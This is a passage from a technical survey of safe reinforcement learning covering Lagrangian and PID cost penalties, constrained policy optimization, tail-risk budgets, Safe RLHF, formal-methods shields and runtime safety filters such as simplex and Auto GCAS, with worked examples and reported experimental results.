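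The slope of g at λ is d − J_c(π), where π is the best controller at that price. To bring g down, the program moves λ against the slope:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. Suppose the price is 0.1, the step size is 0.01, and the latest batch of episodes had an average cost of 40 against a budget of 25. The new price is 0.1 + 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.25, so the next update penalises each unit of cost two and a half times as heavily. If the cost then fell to 20, the price would drop to 0.20. The maximum stops the price from becoming negative, which would reward unsafe behaviour.

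In practice, the program improves the controller a little, measures the cost, adjusts the penalty weight λ and repeats, rather than finding the best controller for each value of λ. The improvement step often uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes to the controller in any one update. Stooke and colleagues forecast future reward and future cost separately, because a single forecast of r − λc would go out of date whenever λ changed. They also divide the combined update by 1 + λ so that a large λ does not cause an overly large update.

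*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* proposes RCPO, which uses a single forecast of the penalised reward. Because the penalty weight changes, RCPO updates the forecast fastest, the controller more slowly and the weight slowest. It uses the discounted penalty in the forecast only to guide the controller, and adjusts the weight according to the original constraint.

### Why the price oscillates

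Each update adds α times the latest excess over the budget to the Lagrange multiplier, so the multiplier reflects a running total of past excesses. Engineers call this integral control, and it reacts late. If the cost stays 15 above the budget for 20 updates, with α = 0.01, the multiplier rises by 3. It peaks just as the cost comes down to the budget, so it keeps pushing the cost lower. If the cost then settles 5 below the budget, the multiplier takes 60 updates to fall by 3. Meanwhile, the controller earns less reward than it could, and once the multiplier is low, the cost climbs again.

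Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern in most of the tasks they tried, with the Lagrange multiplier and the constrained quantity rising and falling a quarter of a cycle apart. Proofs that Lagrangian training converges require the multiplier to change more slowly than the controller. This makes the problem worse, because training can produce many controllers that exceed the safety limit before the multiplier catches up.

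A sudden gain in skill can raise a robot's safety cost faster than a Lagrangian method raises the penalty weight. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, this happened when a robot learned to run, after its cost had stayed roughly within the limit for about 350 iterations. In an easier task, starting with a penalty weight of 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but substantially reduced the reward.

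Stooke and colleagues' remedy is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative, a technique that engineers use widely in industry. Let Δ be the current excess J_c − d, let I be the running total of excesses, and let ∂ be the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The price is then

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂),

where the three gains K set the strength of each term. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

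The proportional term makes the Lagrange multiplier respond immediately to changes in cost. With K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.05 and K_D = 0, a running total of 100 and a current cost of 40 against a limit of 25 give a multiplier of 0.05 × 15 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.75. If the next batch has a cost of only 20, the running total falls to 95 and the multiplier to 0.70. With the running total alone, the multiplier would have fallen only from 1.00 to 0.95. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still below the limit.

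Stooke and colleagues tested PID control in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur cost for touching hazards. On a hard task with a 12-jointed robot, adding the proportional term removed the oscillations in cost at every cost limit from 50 to 200 and kept the reward high. A larger integral gain, K_I, also removed them, but it made the Lagrange multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the long-run reward.

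Later results are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. Spoor and colleagues compared the two on eight tasks, with ten runs per setting, and found that neither was consistently better. These are their averages for the four navigation tasks, taken from the last 5% of training:

| Task | Budget | Ordinary update: return | Ordinary update: cost | PID: return | PID: cost |
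|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 42.4 | 9.6 | 41.3 | 4.1 |
| Circle | 25 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 46.1 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |
| Button | 10 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| Button | 25 | 5.6 | 26.7 | 5.4 | 24.9 |
| Push | 10 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| Push | 25 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 5.5 | 20.4 |

On the Goal task with a cost limit of 10, PID earned more than three times as much reward as the ordinary update, but it incurred nearly three times the permitted cost. Poor tuning may partly explain the excess. Spoor and colleagues used gains of 0.0001 on every task, while Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their main comparisons. If PID works only with the right gains, though, designers have to guess three numbers instead of one.

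The results in the table also depend on the budget. Cutting it from 25 to 10 barely affected the return on the Circle task but reduced it by about 70% on the Goal task under the ordinary update. Spoor and colleagues observe that researchers often set the budget arbitrarily, and that the ranking of methods depends on it.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to reduce the dependence on gains. It estimates how much the safety cost is drifting for reasons other than the Lagrange multiplier, such as the controller's own learning, and adjusts the multiplier to compensate. It also starts with a temporary limit equal to the current safety cost and smoothly tightens it towards the real one. On a simulated racing-car task, PPO broke the limit 81% of the time during training with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier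 and 72% with PID. The new method was a large improvement but still broke the limit 47% of the time.

### Predicting the cost of each update

Lagrangian methods respond to a violation after it occurs, whereas constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, estimates how an update will affect the cost before making it.

The estimate relies on advantages. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s, compared with what the current controller π would incur from there on average. For any new controller π′,

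J_c(π′) = J_c(π) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ),

where the average is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. The program has no data from π′ yet, so CPO uses the states that π visited instead. This works well only if the two controllers behave alike. CPO therefore searches within a trust region, the set of controllers whose action probabilities differ from those of π by at most δ on average. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical controllers.

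Each update goes as follows:

1. Run the current controller for a batch of episodes and estimate its cost and its advantages for both reward and cost.
2. Replace the reward and cost near the current parameters θₖ with straight-line approximations, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. The program then looks for the θ that maximises gᵀ(θ − θₖ) subject to c + bᵀ(θ − θₖ) ≤ 0 and ½(θ − θₖ)ᵀH(θ − θₖ) ≤ δ. Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, c is the current cost minus the budget, and H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows.
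3. If some θ meets both conditions, solve for the best one.
4. If none does, take a recovery step, which ignores the reward and moves in the direction that lowers the cost fastest within the trust region.
5. Shorten the step until the estimates from the sampled data satisfy the original limits.

Step 3 also produces a Lagrange multiplier for the safety constraint. CPO computes this multiplier from scratch at every update, so it doesn't accumulate past violations of the limit.

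Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far the cost can exceed the budget after an ideal update:

J_c(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new controller's actions have in any state. Take γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. The allowance above the budget is √0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1/0.0001, or about 140. With a budget of 25, the theorem promises a cost of no more than 165. If each unsafe step costs 1, even a controller that is always unsafe has a discounted cost of only 100, so the promise rules out nothing.

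An ε of 0.1 is also optimistic, since one additional unsafe step in some state would raise it to about 1. The allowance shrinks with the square root of δ, so reducing the allowance to 1 would take a trust region about 20,000 times smaller, and training would barely progress. When they designed the method, Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that would in theory keep every controller within the budget, provided the first one was, but they judged its steps too small to use.

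"Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) describes a program that learned to predict the chance of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps and counted this prediction as additional cost. This safety margin made up for almost all of the error from CPO's approximations.

In the original experiments, a point-like robot, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid ran in circles inside a safe zone. The point-like and four-legged robots also collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit on every task, and almost exactly at the limit on the easier ones. A Lagrangian method with the same trust-region updates usually met the limit by the end of training but overshot or undershot it earlier.

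These results showed that neural networks with thousands of parameters could learn under a cost limit, but CPO's lead did not last. Stooke and colleagues, who include Achiam, report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in a 2019 comparison in Safety Gym. CPO is also slower to compute because it has to search for an acceptable step length.

### Moving first and correcting afterwards

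CPO looks for the best update that satisfies the limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first takes the step that most improves the reward within the trust region, ignoring the cost. If the result breaks the limit, it then moves to the closest controller that meets it. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) also corrects the controller by projection, and its guarantees cover a widely used way of estimating advantages. FOCOPS, which *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes among its predecessors, first solves for the ideal action probabilities without requiring that a neural network be able to produce them. It then fits the network to that solution.

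These methods all limit the expected cost. Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, object that such methods typically guarantee nothing about individual trajectories. Their method starts from a backup controller known to be safe and adds a neural network whose output is initially zero, so the first controller is the backup. It tests recent changes to the network's weights on sampled trajectories, estimates which nearby weights are safe, and pulls each update back into that region. If the starting point is safe and every correction succeeds, every later controller is safe on the trajectories considered.

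That guarantee depends on how abruptly safety can change as the weights change, which the program must estimate from samples. The program starts with an optimistic estimate and raises it when the data contradict it. The experiments were small, covering a regression problem and a simple motion-control task with a malicious teacher. The method also needs a trustworthy backup controller, and many designers turn to constrained learning because they lack one.

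### Budgeting for the worst episodes

The main objection to CMDP methods is that a budget on average cost permits rare disasters, as Tetteh and Fleming's tests of CPO illustrated. Lowering the average does not always reduce the extremes. *Saute RL* reports an experiment with a simulated car in which PID Lagrangian training had a lower mean cost than CPO (13.72 against 16.75), but one episode in a hundred cost at least 83, against 73 for CPO.

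Defenders of constrained learning reply that the budget need not apply to the mean cost. One variant in the same experiment instead limited conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. Its mean cost was only 1.02, but its 99th-percentile cost was still 39. *Saute RL* proposes adding the remaining safety budget to the state the controller observes. This method reduced the mean cost to 0.22 and the 99th-percentile cost to zero, with an average reward of 2.81, against 2.91 for CPO.

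Extreme value policy optimization (EVO), the method of Gao and colleagues, keeps most of CPO but reserves part of the budget for bad episodes. The program computes the mean cost and takes the samples above it. It then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed the mean. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, favours this curve because the amounts by which many kinds of data exceed a high threshold come to follow it. Under the curve, an excess is larger than z with probability

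(1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. EVO picks the z that only a chosen small share of excesses go beyond, and requires the mean plus z to stay within the budget d.

With σ = 5 and ξ = 0.2, for example, one excess in ten is larger than z = 25 × (10^0.2 − 1), or about 14.6. A budget of 25 then limits the mean cost to 10.4. If 40% of episodes cost more than the mean, about 4% will exceed the budget. A designer could create the same margin by lowering the budget by hand, but EVO recalculates it as the tail changes. Because extreme samples are scarce, EVO also replays them more often in training, and it reweights data from earlier controllers to steady the fit.

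Gao and colleagues tested EVO on eight tasks, four in navigation and four in running or swimming under a speed limit, with six random seeds and a budget of 25. In navigation, the first controllers exceeded the budget, but EVO soon brought the cost down and kept it down. Where the first controller was already within the budget, EVO stayed within it throughout training. Training took about 12 hours, compared with 11.5 for CPO, and fitting the tail took only about eight seconds.

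Gao and colleagues also scored each method by its average return divided by its rate of violations, and EVO came first on seven of the eight tasks. It beat CPO by a wide margin, for example 0.267 to 0.169 on one car task. It only slightly beat some methods that already aim for zero violations, for example 0.250 to 0.245 on the four-legged robot task.

The theory behind EVO is weaker than these results. Its main theorem still bounds the expected cost, and it lowers CPO's ceiling from d plus an allowance to d − z plus the same allowance. The allowance was about 140 in the earlier numerical example, so z would have to reach about 140 to guarantee an expected cost within the budget. But z cannot exceed the budget of 25, because the expected cost plus z must stay within it.

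The fit is another weak point because EVO used 20 samples in these experiments, too few to be likely to include a disaster that strikes one episode in a thousand. The estimate of such a disaster therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Extreme value theory also applies to high thresholds, but EVO sets its threshold at the mean, and Gao and colleagues accept that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones. EVO provides good evidence that a constrained learner can reduce the violations it encounters, but little evidence about violations too rare to appear in training.

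### The same price in language models

Language model developers also use the Lagrangian update. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Safe RLHF, a 2024 extension described in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness. It then uses PPO to maximise expected helpfulness while keeping expected harmfulness below a limit d, with a penalty weight that adjusts during training. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar update to a small language model, Pythia-70m, and raises the penalty weight whenever the expected cost exceeds the limit.

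The objection to averages also applies here, since many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists successors that replace the limit on average cost. The Seldonian method for RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee, and another method constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer.

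## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield computed from a model

Constrained training learns about danger from unsafe actions already taken. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, start from what engineers know beforehand. Engineers know that a self-driving car must stop at red lights, and roughly how far it travels before it stops. The car still has to learn which driving style a particular passenger prefers, because nobody can specify that in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) argue that what engineers already know is enough to guarantee safety before learning starts. Their program computes a shield from a safety rule and a simple model of the surroundings. The shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation of the rule, from the first random trial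 onwards.

The proof makes no assumption about how the controller works or how much it has learned, so it covers a half-trained neural network as well as an evolved controller. The model can also omit anything irrelevant to the rule. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to play an Atari submarine game from screen images. The rule specified when the submarine must surface, so the shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers it had picked up.

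### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in some unknown way, so the controller has to learn when to open the valve. Building the shield takes four steps:

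1. Write the rule as an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one observation and one action per second and enters an error state if they violate the rule. For the tank, it has to remember how recently the valve moved.
2. Write another automaton for what the tank can do. With the valve open at level 50, for instance, the next level can be anything from 50 to 52. This model needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that the real tank might do.
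3. Combine the two into a game, in which each state pairs a state of the rule with a state of the model. The tank's game has 602 states. At every turn the environment picks any observation that the model permits, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the game ever reaches an error state.
4. Solve the game. The program discards the error states, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a discarded one, and repeats this until no more states drop out. The states that remain are the safe set.

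The shield allows an action only if every next state possible under the model lies in the safe set. For the tank, the controller may not open the valve when the level is above 93. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, which would raise a level of 93 to 99 but a level of 94 to the forbidden 100. The program computes this limit, which is not written in the rule, by working backwards from the overflow.

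Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield always leaves the controller at least one action and that it is permissive, meaning it blocks an action only if some course of events in the model would then break the rule whatever the controller did. A vaguer model therefore gives a stricter shield. If the engineers knew only that the inflow never exceeds 5 litres per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve at levels above 84. Leaving out a real possibility, such as a faulty valve that lets in 3 litres per second, is worse because the proof no longer holds.

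Computing a shield for a small problem is quick. It took 0.6 and 2 seconds for two grid worlds and less than a second for the tank. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still hitting walls at the end of training.

### Masking a choice or correcting it

Some shields limit the controller to a list of allowed actions before it chooses, which is called pre-shielding or action masking. Suppose a controller would go north with probability 60%, east with probability 30% and stay put with probability 10%, and the shield forbids north. Masking removes north and rescales the other two probabilities, so the controller goes east 75% of the time and stays put 25%.

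A post-shield lets the controller choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. If the replacement is always to stay put, the same controller now stays put 70% of the time, although it rates going east higher. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) mentions less disruptive replacements, such as the allowed action that the controller rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues had the controller rank several actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one.

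Masking works only with learning algorithms that accept a changing list of actions. Correction works with any controller, including one that has finished training, but during training the designer must decide what reward to give an action that the shield replaces. If the controller proposes north and the shield substitutes east, punishing north teaches the controller to avoid it but doesn't guarantee that it will. Giving north the reward that east earned does no harm while the shield is on, but the controller may then learn to propose unsafe actions freely, much as an evolved controller can come to depend on its filter. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training with either choice.

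### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield treats anything that can happen as if it will. On a slippery floor, where almost any step could end badly, it may block nearly everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the yes-or-no model with a Markov decision process and computed the risk of each action. That risk is the probability of eventually failing if the controller takes the action now and then does whatever is safest:

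risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

where m(s′) is 1 if s′ is a failure, and otherwise the lowest risk of any action available in s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is acceptable.

For example, suppose a robot's task is to travel east along a slope, modeled as a small grid. The slope has a ledge of firm ground at the top, two rows of ice below it, and a sheer drop below the ice. On the ledge, the robot moves as intended. On the ice, any move fails with probability 0.1, and the robot slides down one row instead.

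The safest action on the upper ice is to climb toward the ledge, but one time in ten this leads to the lower ice instead. The lowest risk on the upper ice is therefore U = 0.1L, where L is the lowest risk on the lower ice. Climbing from the lower ice leads to the upper ice with probability 0.9 and over the edge with probability 0.1, so L = 0.9U + 0.1. Solving the two equations gives L = 0.1/0.91, or 11.0%, and U = 1.1%. The risks of the other actions can be calculated from these values. For example, moving east on the upper ice has a risk of 0.9 × 1.1% + 0.1 × 11.0%, or 2.1%.

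| Robot's position | Action | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | Move east | 0% |
| Ledge | Step down to the upper ice | 1.1% |
| Upper ice | Climb to the ledge | 1.1% |
| Upper ice | Move east | 2.1% |
| Upper ice | Step down to the lower ice | 11.0% |
| Lower ice | Climb to the upper ice | 11.0% |
| Lower ice | Move east | 19.9% |

With a threshold of 20%, the shield allows every action in the table except walking over the edge. At 5% it also forbids stepping down to the lower ice. The robot can still slide there by accident, where no action meets the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback. Pranger and Könighofer's shields allow the least risky action in that case, which here is climbing. At 2% the robot may step onto the upper ice but not travel along it, so it can't use the ice as a route. At 1% the robot must stay on the ledge, as it would under a classical shield.

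Jansen and colleagues instead used a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available. If the designer allows up to twice the lowest risk, the robot can't leave the ledge, because the lowest risk there is zero. On the lower ice, it may move east at a risk of 19.9%, because the safest action there has a risk of 11.0%. A relative threshold always leaves at least one action available, but it allows more added risk the more danger the robot is already in.

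### From a limit on each step to a limit on the whole run

The robot's total risk can exceed 5% even with a 5% threshold, because the shield allows a move east on the upper ice however often the robot has already made it. Each attempt has a 10% chance of a slide to the lower ice, and the climb back has a 10% chance of a fall, so the chance of a fall is 1% per attempt. After 50 attempts, the chance that the robot has fallen is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

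Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make failure likely. They consider computing each risk by assuming the worst possible later choices, but this can leave the controller with no allowed actions. On the slope, even standing on the ledge would have a risk of 100%, because the worst possible controller would climb down and walk over the edge.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and leave alone every controller that already meets it. Their proof rests on a situation like this one. A coin toss sends a robot to room A or room B, each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the total risk may be up to 50%. A controller that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but one that takes it in both always fails. When the robot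 is in room A, the shield cannot determine what the controller would have done in room B, so it must either risk exceeding the limit or interfere with a controller that was within it.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield uses the worst case for branches it did not observe. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a classical shield would. An optimistic shield uses the best case and allows only the safest actions once the risk taken so far exceeds the limit. It blocked few actions, but its guarantee is weaker. They also built shields from logs of past situations and choices, allowing more actions as long as the total risk stayed within the limit. These shields were safe and much more permissive than the pessimistic kind, but they can require very large logs.

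Another solution is to make the controller decide before the coin toss how much risk it will accept after each outcome. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the controller a risk budget. With each action, it must also assign a new budget to every possible next state, and the probability-weighted average of these budgets may not exceed the current one. A budget of 50% before the toss can become 100% in room A and zero in room B, or the reverse, but not 100% in both.

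On the slope, a total risk budget of 5% lets the robot attempt four moves east along the upper ice before it has to climb back to the ledge. The total risk is 4.5%, and a fifth attempt would raise it to 5.1%.

### Where the model comes from

All of these guarantees require a model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the main downside of their approach. They argue that some such knowledge is unavoidable, because without it there is no way to know which actions are safe. Partial knowledge can be enough to start from. When Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on the arcade game Pac-Man, they took the layout of each maze as given but learned how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes.

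Writing the model also takes expertise that few reinforcement learning researchers have. Pranger and Könighofer try to remove this obstacle with software that generates the model. Their library, MiniGridSafe, lets a user design a grid world with slippery tiles and hostile characters, and writes the matching model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. A companion tool, tempestpy, computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and passes the allowed actions to the learner as a mask.

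In one demonstration, a controller had to reach a goal near lava, crossing tiles where it slipped with probability 0.1. Pranger and Könighofer trained it without a shield and with shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, averaging five runs of each. The shielded controllers earned high rewards early and rarely touched the lava. The unshielded one reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second demonstration, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield treated it as an adversary that always makes the move worst for the controller. With a threshold of zero, the shielded controller learned to reach the goal while avoiding capture, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

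The model in these tests is correct because the library generates it from the same description as the simulated world. Engineers with a real warehouse robot have no such description, so they have to write a model and check it against the warehouse. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add automatic translation for a robotics simulator, which would help only as far as the simulator is accurate.

### When the probabilities are estimates

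Even when engineers know which outcomes are possible, they may not know how likely each one is. Suppose they test the ice 100 times and the robot slides 10 times. The obvious estimate is 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. If the true probability of sliding is 17.6%, moving east on the upper ice has a risk of 6.6% instead of 2.1%, and a shield with a 5% threshold should forbid it.

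Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute their shield for the worst case within such intervals. They sample the outcomes of each action in each state, build an interval for every transition probability, and make the intervals wide enough that, with a stated confidence, they all contain the true probabilities. The guarantee then applies to the real system with that confidence. More data makes the shield less strict. With 100 slides in 1,000 tests, the interval narrows to 8.2–12.0%, the worst-case risk of moving east falls to 3.0%, and the move becomes acceptable again.

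Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game. One shield used the true probabilities, and another used simple estimates without intervals. The other two used intervals; one had a list of the possible transitions, and the other had only a minimum probability for any transition that exists. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, set the confidence level at 95%, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

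The shields built from simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety target when there were few or a moderate number of samples. Both interval shields met the target but earned less when they had little data. With very little data in the slippery Pac-Man game, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the target. The experiments are a lenient test, however, because four of the six tasks allowed failure in up to half of all runs, and each safety measurement used only 15 episodes. The proof is stronger evidence than these measurements, provided that the list of possible transitions or the minimum probability is correct. The method needs one of these because samples alone cannot rule out a transition.

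Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could sample every action in a simulator, but sometimes engineers have only records of how an existing controller behaved, and trying new actions would be dangerous or expensive. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a fixed dataset of such records. They again put an interval around each probability. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data. The shield allows an action if, even in the worst case, the controller can still have a high enough probability of reaching its target without entering an unsafe state. A learning algorithm then improves on the existing controller using only allowed actions, and falls back on a shielded version of that controller where there is little data.

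Experiments with the shield covered four problems with 26 to about 118,000 states. Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times, and both the average and the ten worst results were recorded. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest problem, another version of Pac-Man, the average of the ten worst shielded results was better than the overall unshielded average at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded controllers trained on small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

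Galesloot and colleagues' guarantee rests on the assumption that the unsafe states and possible transitions are known. Their threshold applies to each state separately, so it does not limit the risk over a whole run. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is related work on shields that learn their model while in use.

### Too many states

Each detail in the model multiplies the number of states. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' Pac-Man game, 28 cells can each hold a coin, which gives up to 2²⁸, or about 268 million, arrangements of coins for every arrangement of Pac-Man and the ghost. The model can leave out the coins because they don't affect whether the ghost catches Pac-Man, which reduces it to 4,624 states. The controller can still see the coins and learn to collect them.

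This works less well when there are many dangers. For a classic Pac-Man maze, Jansen and colleagues reduced a model of about 10⁵⁰ states to one of about 10¹². That was still too large to solve whole, so they treated each ghost separately and calculated the risk only ten steps ahead. The calculation for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core. With one ghost in a small maze, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, no controller won a game with or without the shield. The shield improved the scores, but looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded.

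Pranger and Könighofer's tool still has to list every state individually, which limits it to small problems. Joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so no finite list describes them exactly, and engineers often use other kinds of safety filter for them.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) shield whole behaviours instead of single steps, which lets the shield look further ahead without a larger model. Their controller chooses among four options, such as "drive to the next crossing on the left". A small set of logical rules gives the probability that each step is safe. A neural network learns from experience to predict the probability that every step of an option will be safe, so the method needs no model of how traffic moves. The shield then multiplies the controller's preference for each option by that predicted probability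 and rescales the results.

The tests used ten random seeds and two simulated city maps, where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On the larger map, a 43 × 43 grid, the method had 87% fewer violations than the same controller without a shield and 83% fewer than a Lagrangian method, even though the network was learning at the same time. On the smaller map, the car repeated its previous move with probability 0.3, whatever the controller chose. The method had 75% fewer violations there than a shield that checked only the next step, and 98% fewer when the network had trained beforehand.

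These shields reduce risk but do not guarantee safety. Suppose a controller assigns an 80% probability to a dangerous action and 20% to the alternative, and the network estimates their chances of being safe at 10% and 90%. Multiplying each action's two probabilities gives weights of 0.08 and 0.18. After normalization, the controller would still choose the dangerous action 31% of the time.

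## Filtering actions in continuous systems

For continuous systems, control engineers build safety filters from equations of motion instead of a list of states. Like a shield, such a filter can guard any controller, including one written by hand.

One such filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects fighter pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce filters for controllers of every kind.

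Hobbs and colleagues favor safety filters because they leave less to prove. Commercial aviation requires dangerous failures to be "extremely improbable", which means about one per billion flight hours. Showing this through tests at 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion flight hours without a failure. A proof about the filter is more practical because the filter has only one task. The proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it each time they retrain that controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter should increase confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in its main controller.

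### The safe set

A machine can be within every safety limit now and still be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking at 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 125 metres to stop. A filter that waited for a violation would act too late to prevent the crash.

The filter therefore has to keep the machine inside a safe set, the states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A car at distance d from a wall, with maximum deceleration a, is in this set if its speed v towards the wall satisfies v² ≤ 2ad. In units where a = 1, the highest safe speed at a distance of 0.5 is 1. At a speed of 1.1, the car will hit the wall even if it brakes fully.

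Engineers rarely have such a simple formula for the safe set. They can use a smaller set if some controller can keep the machine inside it, but the filter will then block some safe actions. The designs below differ mainly in how they find the safe set and what they do at its edge.

### A backup controller and a switch

The simplex architecture has a monitor, a switch and a simple backup controller. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. Sazonov and colleagues' switch around their evolving pole-balancers follows the same design. In the version that relies on simulation, the monitor works as follows at every time step:

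1. Predict the state that the machine would reach after one step of the proposed action.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that state for a fixed time.
3. Pass the action if the simulated machine breaks no limit and ends somewhere that the backup can hold it indefinitely, such as parked or circling at a safe height.
4. Otherwise, hand control to the backup.

This keeps the machine safe because every action that passes leads to a state from which the backup has just succeeded in simulation. Simulating one trajectory is feasible even when the machine's state has many dimensions. Engineers who have a formula for the safe set can skip the simulation and check whether the predicted state is inside the set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes another common check, which shrinks the safe set by the furthest the state could move in one step and switches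 to the backup when the state is outside the smaller set.

Hobbs and colleagues tested these filters on a simulated car that starts at rest, 1.75 units from a wall, with a controller that always requests full acceleration. Under the stopping formula, the car can accelerate until it is about halfway to the wall and must then brake as hard as it can. Abrupt changes like this can wear out a machine's motors. If the main controller regains control as soon as its actions look safe again, it and the backup controller may also alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Some filters prevent this by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition holds.

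The timing of the switch also affects whether people accept the filter. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

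A simplex filter can interfere too much because it simulates only one step of the main controller before the backup takes over. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) show this in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* with a simulated robot that has to reach a goal in a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup controller drives to a pocket in the side wall and waits. Model predictive shielding, which uses the one-step check, repeatedly sent the robot back to the pocket, and the robot never reached the goal.

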